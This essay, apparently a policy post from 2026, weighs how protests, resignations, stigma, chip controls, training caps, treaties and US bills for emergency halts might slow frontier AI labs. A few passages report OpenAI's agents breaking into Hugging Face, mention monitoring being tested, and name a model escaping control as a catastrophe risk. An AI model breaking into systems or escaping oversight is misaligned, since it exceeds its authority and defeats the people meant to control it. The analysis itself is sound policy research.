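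Daniel Kokotajlo has noticed something similar since leaving OpenAI. He wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from present systems to superintelligence within a few years. According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, current researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind tell him the scenario seems less wild to them than to the public, because many of them expect something like it.

Even in Gates's interviews, more than three times as many people changed their beliefs as did something new at work, which could be as little as reading a paper. Leaving a job is a far bigger step. People in Gates's sample who expected AGI were somewhat more likely to accept the arguments about risk, but expecting AGI can also push people the other way. In a survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to favour developing AI fast. Of all respondents, four in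 ten said that AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, and 29 percent wanted to push ahead.

So a campaigner who spends an hour convincing an Anthropic engineer that AI is dangerous has probably wasted most of that time. The engineer is more likely to doubt that leaving would help, so it would be more useful to discuss who would replace them and what else they could do. lc thought arguing could be worthwhile even if the researcher stayed, because someone newly worried might keep the job out of inertia and push the lab towards safety from inside.

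### Experiments on protest

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on how protests affect observers. Participants learned about protests by various movements, including animal rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion groups. Some learned about moderate protests, and others about harmful or highly disruptive actions, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property.

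Participants supported a movement less when its protesters used more extreme tactics, and in five of the six experiments they also became less favourable to its cause. Their politics and earlier views on the issue made little difference. They saw the extreme actions as immoral, felt less connected to the protesters and stopped identifying with them. This creates a dilemma for movements, because extreme actions are also good at attracting publicity and pressuring institutions.

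A radical group can still help a moderate one. In two experiments with 2,772 people, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) described a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, sometimes alongside a radical group. People supported the moderate group more when the radical one used tactics such as property destruction, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

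Something similar may have happened in Britain in November 2022, when Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the protests. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much milder group. This was not an experiment, so something else could have caused both changes.

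Applying these results to lab staff takes some guesswork. The participants were members of the public, mostly reading about a dispute that didn't involve them, whereas a lab engineer who walks past a protest is its target. If people turn against protesters because they can't identify with them, that reaction should be stronger in someone whose friends and employer are under attack. But lab staff know far more about AI than a typical participant knows about animal testing, so a protester's behavior should change their view of the danger less.

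Lab staff may differ from the public in other ways too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey, about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement. The surveys differed in timing and context, but if the gap is real, the sort of people labs recruit may be harder to alarm than voters.

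The benefit to moderates depends on whether staff can tell the groups apart. Many can, because they have friends at safety organisations. After a week of loud protests outside the office, they might find a recruiter from a safety nonprofit reasonable by comparison. The nonprofit would also need to keep some distance from the protesters, since Simpson and his colleagues tested groups that were clearly separate.

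### Protests outside the labs

Protests at labs have so far been small and mostly mild by the standards of these experiments. In June 2025, members of PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office. They accused Google of breaking a promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety testing.

That September, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and called on the company to stop the race. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside DeepMind in London and asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading labs did. Trazzi stopped after about a week because of his health, and Reichstadter continued for about a month. Neither company agreed to the demands during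 the strikes, and no employee appears to have resigned because of them.

A hunger striker mainly harms themselves, so Feinberg's findings about highway blockades are weak evidence about these protests. The protesters' demand to DeepMind was also well suited to avoiding a backlash. They asked one executive for a conditional promise, which any employee could support without admitting that their own work was wrong.

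The conflict's clearest recorded effect on staff has been harmful. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay indoors after a reported threat of violence from a man who had been associated with Stop AI, a group that had blocked the company's doors. Employees were reportedly also advised to remove their badges when leaving the building. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence, but people who have had to hide where they work are unlikely to stop and talk to even peaceful protesters.

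Protesters marched in San Francisco in July 2026. In the same month, more than 1,300 lab employees signed the letter about slowing automated AI research, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It is therefore hard to tell whether the march changed minds at the labs, and the break-in seems a much more likely cause of alarm. The letter is some evidence against the backlash objection, because many staff were still willing to put their names to one of the critics' main concerns after several years of protests and harsh words online. More might have signed if the critics had been gentler.

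### Do outside evaluators lose access?

Some critics depend on the labs' cooperation. METR can't examine an unreleased model unless the company gives it access, and a manager who feels under attack from "AI safety people" may not distinguish between METR and a protest group. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises Scott Alexander's related worry that criticism mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies. Those are also the companies most likely to give evaluators access.

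In an online discussion about whether lab staff should publicly call for a halt, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind worried that doing so would lead senior managers to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers and stop listening to them on technical decisions. He thought this had already happened to some degree, because leaders at other companies had watched several waves of safety staff leave OpenAI and had seen its board try to remove Sam Altman, which many people took for a coup. He recommended arguing the case on internal channels, where it would cause less embarrassment.

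A former OpenAI researcher disagreed. He once believed in quiet influence but came to think it achieves little in the long run, because most people in an organisation follow what others seem to think, and a few who speak honestly can change that. He also remembered being afraid to speak publicly even when he hardly cared whether he kept his job. If that is common, managers may be less hostile to criticism than their staff imagine. But both men were talking about employees who speak out. A manager has less reason to punish METR for a protest by strangers.

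A commenter on lc's post raised a similar concern about governments. Some AI policy groups hope to be the trusted experts ministers call in a crisis, when drastic measures suddenly become possible, as Covid lockdowns did. The commenter thought ministers might not call a group known for stirring up grassroots protest.

The events of autumn 2026 don't suggest that evaluators are suffering because of other people's criticism. Condemnation of the labs was probably louder than ever after Jacob Coxon's resignation, yet METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, and OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research test its monitoring from inside. METR had itself published an embarrassing report on OpenAI's agents a few weeks before Coxon resigned. Public anger may even have helped the evaluators, since a company the public distrusts has a greater need for outsiders to vouch for it.

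Companies can also restrict access less visibly, by answering fewer questions or redacting more of a report, and outsiders would struggle to connect these changes with a protest. Both companies redacted some of METR's findings. OpenAI also fired Tomek Korbak, its main contact for METR, though protesters had nothing to do with his dismissal.

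## Does a bad reputation cost a lab recruits?

Criticism of a lab also reaches students and engineers who haven't applied to it yet. If they come to see lab work as shameful, the lab may get fewer applications or have to pay more to fill jobs. The mix of people it hires may also change, because those who care most about the criticism are the first to look for work elsewhere. A campaign could therefore slow a lab even if nobody resigns, but it could also leave the lab working just as fast and with less care.

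### Losing applicants

A lab that picks the best of 100 applicants loses little if some of them drop out. The table shows how good the best applicant is likely to be before and after half drop out, if ability follows a bell curve, the lab can tell who is best, and the dropouts are random. The figures are in standard deviations above the average applicant. About one applicant in six is more than one standard deviation above average.

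| Applicants per post | Best applicant | Best applicant if half drop out | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.25 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.16 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |

If only 20 of the 100 drop out, the loss is 0.08, which a lab would struggle to notice.

Some posts at a lab have very few possible applicants. If only ten people in the world have carried out the largest kind of training run and five of them refuse to work for a lab, a thousand more applications from new graduates won't replace those five. The lab has to offer the other five more money, spend years training someone, or manage without. A campaigner can therefore learn very little from the total number of applications. There is also some evidence that the best applicants are the most likely to drop out, in which case the lab loses more than the table shows.

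### What reputation does to applications and pay

The economists Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a real firm and advertised jobs at different rates of pay. They told some job-seekers that the firm's work had a social purpose. This raised the number of applicants by 25 percent, about as much as a 36 percent pay increase would have, and it attracted more productive people.

In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) offered a one-minute job interpreting images to 434 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for very small tasks. She told a random selection of them about the employer's charitable giving, then asked every worker for the lowest pay they would accept, up to 30 cents. Workers got the job only if a randomly chosen payment was at least that much, so they couldn't gain by exaggerating.

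Workers who read about the charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, and the others asked for 15.8. That difference of about 12 percent was only marginally significant. The effect was much clearer among workers with perfect ratings from past employers. Without reading about the charity, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and reading about it removed about 6 cents of that premium.

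Burbano then worked with a start-up that was hiring for data entry on Elance, a site for larger freelance jobs. The 79 applicants bid $131 on average if they had read nothing about the company's values, and $73 if they had read that it wanted to be socially responsible. Without the most extreme bids, the gap was around $30. The message also mentioned excellent service to customers, which may have affected the bids too.

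The result for top-rated workers is the encouraging one for a campaign against AI labs. If the best researchers also care most about an employer's conduct, a lab with a bad reputation will lose the people it can least replace. But earning a perfect rating on Mechanical Turk takes far less skill than designing a frontier model. Burbano also found signs that workers took the charity as evidence that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them well, whereas a researcher can think a lab is reckless and still expect it to treat its employees well. And these experiments tested what an employer gains from a good reputation, which may not equal what it loses from a bad one.

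Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, asked people in Switzerland to rate how moral or immoral various industries were, then compared the ratings with wages from the national labour force survey for 2010 to 2016. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid between 7.4 and 14.8 percent more, depending on who gave the ratings and which industries were included. The comparison controlled for workers' age, experience and managerial duties, among other things, but not for everything that could affect pay. Moneylending, for example, was one of the poorly rated industries and may pay well for reasons unrelated to its reputation.

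The theory behind the comparison is simple. A person takes a job if

w − c − θI ≥ u,

where w is the wage, c is the effort the job takes, I is how immoral people think the job is, θ is how much this particular person minds, and u is what they could get elsewhere. When I goes up, people with a high θ withdraw, and the employer has to raise w until enough of the others accept. Everyone in the job then gets the higher wage, including people who never minded at all.

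A frontier lab could easily afford this. In the earlier buyout example, a lab researcher earned $2.1 million a year. A premium of 9.1 percent, the Swiss estimate from a broadly representative sample, would add about $190,000. For 1,000 researchers that is $190 million a year, less than a quarter of 1 percent of what Anthropic raised when it went public. The premium would also make lab pay more expensive for a charity to match, so campaigners who stigmatise lab work make their own job offers less attractive to anyone who doesn't feel the stigma.

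### Who takes the job anyway

Schneider and colleagues ran two experiments in Zurich to find out who accepts work that others avoid. The 240 people in the first began with a game in which they could earn more by lying about the roll of a die, at the possible expense of another player and of a UNICEF fund for treating children with malaria. Sixty-six of them lied for gain at least once. Everyone then competed for jobs advising a client. The advice was honest in some groups and false in others, where a client who followed it lost money and the fund treated one fewer child.

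Almost everyone wanted the honest job. People who had lied in the game offered to do the dishonest job 91 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for those who had not lied. More than a fifth of those who had not lied never offered to do it, though they could have asked for up to 50 francs a round. On average, the honest job paid around 3 francs, and the dishonest job paid about 2.6 francs more.

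Refusing made sense in that experiment, because a vacancy meant one fewer client got bad advice. In the second experiment, with 354 people, computerised workers filled any job that people refused, so refusing no longer reduced the number of harmful jobs done. The job was to pass on a false statement about gun deaths and to move donations from a gun safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Human workers could give up a fifth of a franc to move less money, but the computerised ones never did. Anyone who only wanted to limit the harm should therefore have tried to get hired.

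The more scrupulous people still applied less often, 79 percent of the time compared with 97 percent for the others, and were 21.5 percentage points less likely to get the job. One participant walked out, knowing that this would not change the donations.

Telling participants that they could do good from inside did not overcome their dislike of taking part in the work. If lab jobs become shameful, some careful people who would have reduced the danger by joining will stay away.

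The people who took the harmful job behaved better than Schneider and colleagues had predicted. They gave up pay to reduce the harm 34 percent of the time. In a mirror-image job that moved money to the gun safety charity, workers gave up pay to increase the benefit 17 percent of the time. Higher wages in the harmful job may have made generosity easier, and the gap that remains after adjusting for wages could be due to chance. Guilt may also have played a part. Feeling virtuous, by contrast, can make people careless. In another field experiment, with more than 1,500 workers, 24 percent more of them shirked when their employer introduced a social responsibility programme, perhaps because they felt they had already done enough good. A lab's reputation for virtue might have a similar effect on its staff, though nobody has tested this.

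In the Zurich jobs, the more scrupulous workers still gave up pay more often than the others, 40 percent of the time compared with 16 percent. So guilt, or good pay, may partly make up for the loss of careful recruits, but an employer with a bad reputation would still do better if it had the people that reputation drove away.

These experiments differ from AI recruitment in how people judge the work. Only 12 percent of participants in the second experiment thought it ethical to move money to the National Rifle Association, whereas many applicants to AI labs think the work will cure diseases. A scrupulous engineer who dismisses the risk of extinction has no reason to avoid a lab because of that risk, so a campaign about extinction would mainly discourage scrupulous people who are worried about it.

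### Facebook, tobacco and oil

The best-known case from the technology industry is Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018, when the public learned that a political consultancy had obtained data on up to 87 million users. TheWrap's *Facebook Struggles to Recruit Top Talent After Scandal-Filled Year (Report)* reports figures that recruiters gave CNBC in May 2019. Among graduates of top universities, the acceptance rate for Facebook's full-time job offers fell from 85 percent before the scandal to between 35 and 55 percent. Among software engineers, it fell from 90 percent in late 2016 to about 50 percent in early 2019.

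Facebook said the numbers were "totally wrong" and pointed to its high rankings as an employer, but it offered no figures of its own in its statement to TheWrap. The recruiters presumably knew their own results but may not have seen the whole company's. The comparison for engineers also starts more than a year before the scandal, so part of the fall could have other causes, such as better offers from competitors.

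Even if the recruiters were right, Facebook could compensate by making more offers. To fill 100 posts, a company has to make 111 offers if 90 percent are accepted and 200 if only 50 percent are. The extra offers mean more work for recruiters, and some go to slightly weaker candidates, but a company with plenty of good applicants still fills its posts. According to TheWrap, Facebook was adding employees at a record pace at the end of 2018.

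Tobacco companies have had a bad reputation for much longer. Schneider and colleagues point out that British American Tobacco and Philip Morris both considered their image enough of a problem for recruitment to disclose it to regulators and shareholders, yet both are still very large companies.

In the oil industry, the effect of stigma is hard to separate from the effect of prices. The number of undergraduates studying petroleum engineering in the United States fell by about three-quarters between 2014 and the early 2020s, while young people were becoming more worried about the climate. But the price of oil also fell, from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016, and companies laid off engineers. Enrolment had also collapsed after the price crash of the 1980s, when few students had heard of climate change. Stigma may help explain why students did not return in 2022, when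 oil was above $100 again, but so may caution, since they had just seen two crashes in six years and could reasonably doubt that the industry would employ them until they retired. The fall in enrolment did not prevent American oil production from reaching a record in 2023.

Oil companies can run for years on the engineers they already have, so a shortage of students takes a long time to affect them. Campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years can't wait that long for a drop in first-year students to affect AI labs.

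### Applications to AI labs in 2026

AI labs do not publish regular figures on how many people apply or turn down offers, so outsiders can't tell whether the resignations and firings of autumn 2026 discouraged anyone. Hiring figures are a poor substitute, but they show no shortage of recruits. Anthropic's staff grew by more than 200 people a month between the end of 2024 and the end of September 2026. That period ends only three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, which is too early to show its effect.

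Lab work may not carry much stigma yet. An Anthropic researcher thought that joining a tobacco company showed worse character than joining an AI lab, and a critic replied that the real difference was several decades of campaigning against tobacco. That is probably part of the reason, but tobacco has also already killed many people, while the worst harms that people fear from AI are still predictions.

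A bad name can also attach to one lab rather than to the whole industry, and applicants can then simply go to a competitor.

### The dispute over the job board

Some people who advise students on reducing AI risk have sent them to the labs. In 2023, the charity 80,000 Hours called working at a leading AI lab an important option to consider and directed interested readers to its list of openings. A critic had complained privately to the charity's staff that its job board included posts at OpenAI and Anthropic in IT support, software engineering, product management and prompt engineering. The board described its jobs as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. The critic published the complaint nine months after writing it. By then the charity had removed one of the jobs, which it thought might involve more capabilities work than the original advertisement had suggested.

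The critic guessed that at least half of the board's readers knew little about the labs' part in the race, and wanted the charity to warn them. The more serious complaint was that such listings lend the labs approval. A lab with plenty of safety-minded recruits can present itself as careful, which helps it resist stricter rules and attract other idealistic engineers. Burbano's results make this plausible. Telling people that an employer does good can lower the pay they ask for, and a recommendation from a charity concerned about AI catastrophe sends that message at no cost to the lab.

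Other forum users asked whether the critic would prefer labs to have less capable or less worried people working on safety. The critic answered that if a safety post was close to ceremonial, the lab should leave it empty and be open about its recklessness. That is reasonable for a ceremonial post, but people outside a lab can rarely tell which posts are ceremonial. The users' argument is much weaker for IT support than for safety research.

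The charity defended jobs outside safety mostly as a way to build a career. It argued that people who are just starting out have little effect on AI either way, but gain skills and contacts that they can later use to reduce the risk. It also guessed that many junior capabilities jobs do no harm. But the charity warned in the same review that jobs in marketing, commercialisation and fundraising were somewhat likely to be harmful. One job the critic had found was for a product manager to build prototypes and learn what users wanted. That sounds a lot like commercialisation, so the charity seems to have advertised the kind of job it warned about.

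A reader of the review compared its question to "Should you work at a leading oil company?" The author replied that burning oil is broadly harmful, whereas it is unclear whether progress in AI capabilities is, and that a careful project at the front of the field could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. The second point is a good reason to work for a lab if one knows it is careful. But when another reader asked how to choose between labs, the author had no confident view beyond thinking that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic took the risk more seriously than other labs.

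In 2024, after the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements, another forum user asked the charity to drop OpenAI from the board altogether. The board's manager replied that listing a job does not mean endorsing the employer, and that some jobs are worth doing even if one disagrees with the organisation's mission. The manager had lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first, and the board had narrowed its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work. The narrower listings resolve the complaint about IT support and product jobs, at least for OpenAI. The complaint about approval still has some force, because an applicant who finds a job on a list of ways to help the world will probably take that as a recommendation.

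The board is unlikely to affect how fast the labs grow, because a company that adds 200 people a month has many other ways to find engineers. The board could affect safety teams more, because they are small and recruit from the people who read it.

### Where safety trainees go

A large share of safety researchers come through charity-funded training programmes. MATS, one of the best known, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 72 replied, a little under half. Of those, 78 percent were working on alignment or related problems, either for an employer or independently, and one person was working on capabilities. Former trainees who had gone into capabilities may have been less likely to reply. The survey also classified people by their work rather than their employer, so its results don't distinguish a safety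 researcher at OpenAI from one at a university.

Labs gain a lot from these programmes, because donors pay for the training and lab researchers who act as mentors can watch a possible recruit work for months before the lab makes an offer. Some labs now run their own programmes. Anthropic has said that more than 40 percent of the first group on its safety fellowship later joined the company full-time.

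If lab jobs became disreputable, nonprofits and government institutes would have more candidates to choose from, but how much they gained would depend on how many posts they could offer. Suppose 100 safety researchers finish training in a year and 40 of them would normally join labs. If stigma halves the number joining labs, 20 more people look for work elsewhere. If nonprofits and governments have money to hire only ten of them, the other ten work without a salary or leave the field.

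The labs would still have 20 safety posts to fill, and would probably fill them with engineers who have thought less about how people could lose control of AI. Later, fewer careful people with lab experience would join outside organisations. The prospect of a lab salary may also help draw ambitious students into safety training.

Stigma can change the mix of people inside a lab even when the lab hardly notices a drop in applications. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 posts, 200 of them worried about catastrophe, and a campaign discourages half of the worried applicants and 5 percent of the rest. Applications fall by only 14 percent, to 860, but only 100 of the remaining applicants are worried. If the lab chooses without regard to their views, it hires about six worried people instead of ten. This adds to the selection effect among existing staff, because the lab would be replacing worried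 people who resign with hires from a less worried pool.

The mix of recruits would change less if lab work lost its prestige with everyone. An engineer who doesn't believe AI threatens extinction may still care what friends and parents think of the job. If 14 percent of each group stayed away, the lab would hire ten worried people, as before. But campaigners have more influence over people who already share their fears than over those parents and friends, so an uneven loss is more likely.

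They could try to reduce it by criticising capabilities jobs rather than whole companies. lc made that exception in 2022 for people doing genuine alignment work at DeepMind. This distinction is hard to keep in a public campaign, because a student who hears that a company is gambling with everyone's lives may never look at its safety vacancies.

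## Could governments contain AI development without persuading staff to leave?

Resignations, job offers and stigma all depend on researchers' decisions. A government can restrict other things a lab needs, above all chips, without any researcher's agreement.

Chips are easier to control than skills. A researcher can explain a training method to colleagues in an afternoon, or take it abroad in their head, but nobody can pass on an advanced chip that way. Gordon Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) reports that three American companies, Nvidia, AMD and Intel, lead the market for AI chips, that TSMC in Taiwan dominates chip manufacturing, and that total AI chip capacity has grown by more than 300 percent a year since 2022. At that rate, at least three-quarters of the capacity is less than a year old, so a country that stopped receiving new chips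 would soon fall far behind.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, because states that secured uranium could enforce rules and negotiate treaties. The comparison is useful, but it makes chips seem a little easier to control than they are. Few businesses want uranium, whereas banks and hospitals rent AI chips for ordinary work, so governments have to monitor how people use chips as well as who owns them.

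### Export controls and chip tracking

The United States requires a licence for sales of advanced AI chips to China. For such controls to work, officials have to know where chips go after the sale. Hendrycks and his coauthors want governments to monitor shipments, keep inventories, check that owners have really scrapped their old chips, and update the software built into chips to report their location.

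American policy has been less strict than that. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 11 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, a loophole that Commerce addressed only in November. That month it put trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company its agents had investigated for suspected smuggling. House leaders of both parties now support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

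Even perfect export controls would mostly slow the countries barred from buying chips. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the head of TSMC worries chip supply will fall short of demand for a long time. An American lab would therefore probably buy any chip that a Chinese lab couldn't. That suits an administration that wants to win the race with China, but it does nothing to slow the leading labs.

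### Limits on the size of training runs

A cap on training would slow the leaders too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes monitoring training above 10^22 operations and banning it above 10^24. Further training of existing models would be banned above 10^23. The rules would apply to any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s.

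The table shows how long these runs would take if each H100 performs 400 trillion operations a second, about the rate Meta achieved when it trained Llama 3. The last row shows the level at which an American bill, the FRONTIER Act, would start to regulate a model.

| Operations | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI: monitoring | 18 days | 7 hours |
| 10^23 | MIRI: no further training of existing models | 6 months | 3 days |
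| 10^24 | MIRI: no training at all | 5 years | 29 days |
| 10^26 | FRONTIER Act: duties begin | 500 years | 8 years |

MIRI's treaty would set a very strict limit on AI training. Developers could not train a model with much more than three times the computation used for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained by 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 operations. A cluster small enough to be exempt would need about five years to reach the limit, so the exemption is fairly safe unless somebody links many small clusters together.

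MIRI's researchers would prefer to limit what a model can do. They chose instead to limit the number of operations used to train it, because operations are relatively easy to define and measure, as they explain in the full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A lab can estimate the size of a training run before it starts, but can find out what the model can do only after the run.

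A fixed limit on training computation becomes less effective as training methods improve. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after three years a run of 10^24 operations produces what once took 27 times as many. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that can lower the limit as methods improve. That would work for a while, but at the same rate of improvement, the agency would have to lower the limit from 10^24 to 10^22 within a little over four years, and the ban would eventually reach home computers.

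MIRI proposes restricting research into better training methods as well. This would make the cap last longer, but governments would then have to police what researchers work on as well as how much compute they use. Inspectors can count chips, but it is much harder to tell whether a mathematician with a laptop is working on a forbidden idea. The limit would be easier to maintain if researchers gave up such work voluntarily.

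A training cap also leaves existing models running. Labs already use these models to do AI research, which is another reason the cap needs the restriction on research.

### Protecting weights and research secrets

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them gets the model without the chips, staff or money used to make it, so theft can undo both export controls and training limits. Hendrycks and his coauthors want states to protect weights from rogue actors the way they protect other sensitive information. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework would require developers to secure their weights and training infrastructure.

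Security slows anyone who would otherwise steal a lab's secrets. It doesn't slow the lab itself, though a lab with a safe lead has less reason to rush. It also can't recall weights that a company has already published. MIRI accepts that people will keep using those weights and tries only to prevent large modifications to them.

Staff departures make secrecy harder to maintain. A researcher who joins a competitor brings knowledge that no security system can delete, so a campaign that moves people between labs helps ideas spread. Strict secrecy also makes it harder for staff to warn anyone, as Mrinank Sharma found. A government that tells labs to guard their secrets more closely should also give employees a safe way to disclose those secrets to a regulator.

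### A treaty with inspectors

MIRI modelled its treaty's statement of purpose on Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors could examine the data in monitored training runs, under rules meant to protect trade secrets and personal information. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft by other people, also borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention and includes protection for whistleblowers. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, MIRI's drafters present their text as an illustration, not a text ready to sign, and say they are not policymakers.

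States might cheat. Anthropic warned in June that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continues while others pause could take the lead. The lower the limit on the size of a training run, the easier it is to break secretly. To finish a run of 10^26 operations in a month, a state needs about 100,000 H100s, which are hard to hide because they draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A run of 10^24 takes only 1,000 chips for a month, which would fit in an ordinary warehouse and are about 0.1 percent of the number that Commerce approved for Chinese buyers. A very low limit is safer if everyone obeys it, but inspectors would have to track nearly every chip in the world to enforce it.

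States might also refuse to join. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that a treaty doesn't need every country, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing can detect and deter AI development by outsiders. This is convincing for most countries but much less so for China, which makes its own AI chips and could continue with fewer and worse ones. Without China, the coalition could delay a rival project but probably not prevent it.

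Hendrycks and his coauthors think superpowers won't trust each other and that each will threaten to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance, by hacking a training run or, at the extreme, attacking a data centre. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Only states could do this, and they would need good intelligence and a clear understanding of what provokes an attack. Hendrycks and his coauthors also recommend putting data centres far from cities.

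The threat might deter a government from ordering a huge, visible project. It is less suited to a danger that grows gradually inside several companies, where no single training run is clearly the one to stop. A mistake could also start a war. The same paper urges states to adopt AI weapons and make more chips at home, so it is not a plan for less AI. It proposes chip controls mainly to keep dangerous systems from terrorists and small hostile states.

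### Legal power to halt training

A government has more control over companies in its own country. In June 2026, the Commerce Department had no AI law to rely on, so it used export controls to order Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both on June 12 and restored access on July 1, the day after the department lifted the controls (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). The order worked at once, but it restricted who could use the models and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know its legal basis (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

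Three proposals would give the government a power designed for this purpose. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office sets out its emergency orders. Two other members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. The third proposal is Anthropic's leaked draft, which *Politico* published in October.

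| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the halt | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Secretary asks |
| What it can stop | Training, internal use, release | Release, perhaps internal use | Training, internal use, release |
| When | Imminent catastrophic risk | After a serious incident | Imminent catastrophic risk |
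| How long | 45 days at first, then renewable orders of 90 days | No stated limit | 45 days, then the government must prove its case again |

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft define a catastrophe as at least about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

Critics of Anthropic's draft objected most to how much the government would have to prove. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how a halt would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm from leaving the model running. Wiblin adds that the government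 would have to show that nothing less restrictive would work. He also doubts that a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction next year would meet the draft's definition of an imminent risk, which is one that is "present or impending".

That last objection is a good one, but it also applies to the bill the critics prefer, because the FRONTIER Act defines imminence in the same words. The Act also makes its own procedure the only way for federal officials to halt a model on these grounds, and it too overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. The important difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop a model on a preliminary finding and defend the decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft lets the model keep running until a judge agrees to halt it.

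The evaluators are another weak point. Under Anthropic's draft, labs would choose and pay the evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that courts should be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces or chemicals, but that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse. He agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. The thresholds for deaths and damage came from California law, and he thought it was probably time to reconsider them. He also promised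 the new wording on the states described earlier.

Mowshowitz replies that workplace accidents are ordinary harms, whereas losing control of AI might be permanent, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue later. He also notes that in a workplace emergency a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the company. Cimino's own comparison therefore supports letting the government act faster than his company's draft would allow.

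A company that ignored a FRONTIER order would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. One continuing violation would cost at most $3.65 billion a year, less than 3 percent of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June. A lab that thought it was months from superintelligence might pay the fines and carry on. The bill's criminal penalties for wilful violations are more likely to deter the people who would have to decide to ignore the order.

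### The danger of giving governments this power

After the Pentagon dispute and the June order, Anthropic has reason to fear a government that can switch off its models. Bullock thinks Anthropic's draft bill is too weak, but he grants that someone who takes safety seriously might want limits on emergency powers that a hostile president could easily abuse. Mowshowitz quotes him in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

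An official could misuse the power by threatening a disfavoured lab, but also by never using it against a favoured one. A judge helps only with the first problem. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court, so that a single Commerce Secretary can't block every case by doing nothing. He would rather leave much of this power with the states, because the federal government already controls the army and the intelligence services, and adding control of AI companies would be dangerous. His fix is simple and keeps the judge, but it doesn't solve the problem of speed. For that, it would be better to use a temporary order that expires unless a court confirms it.

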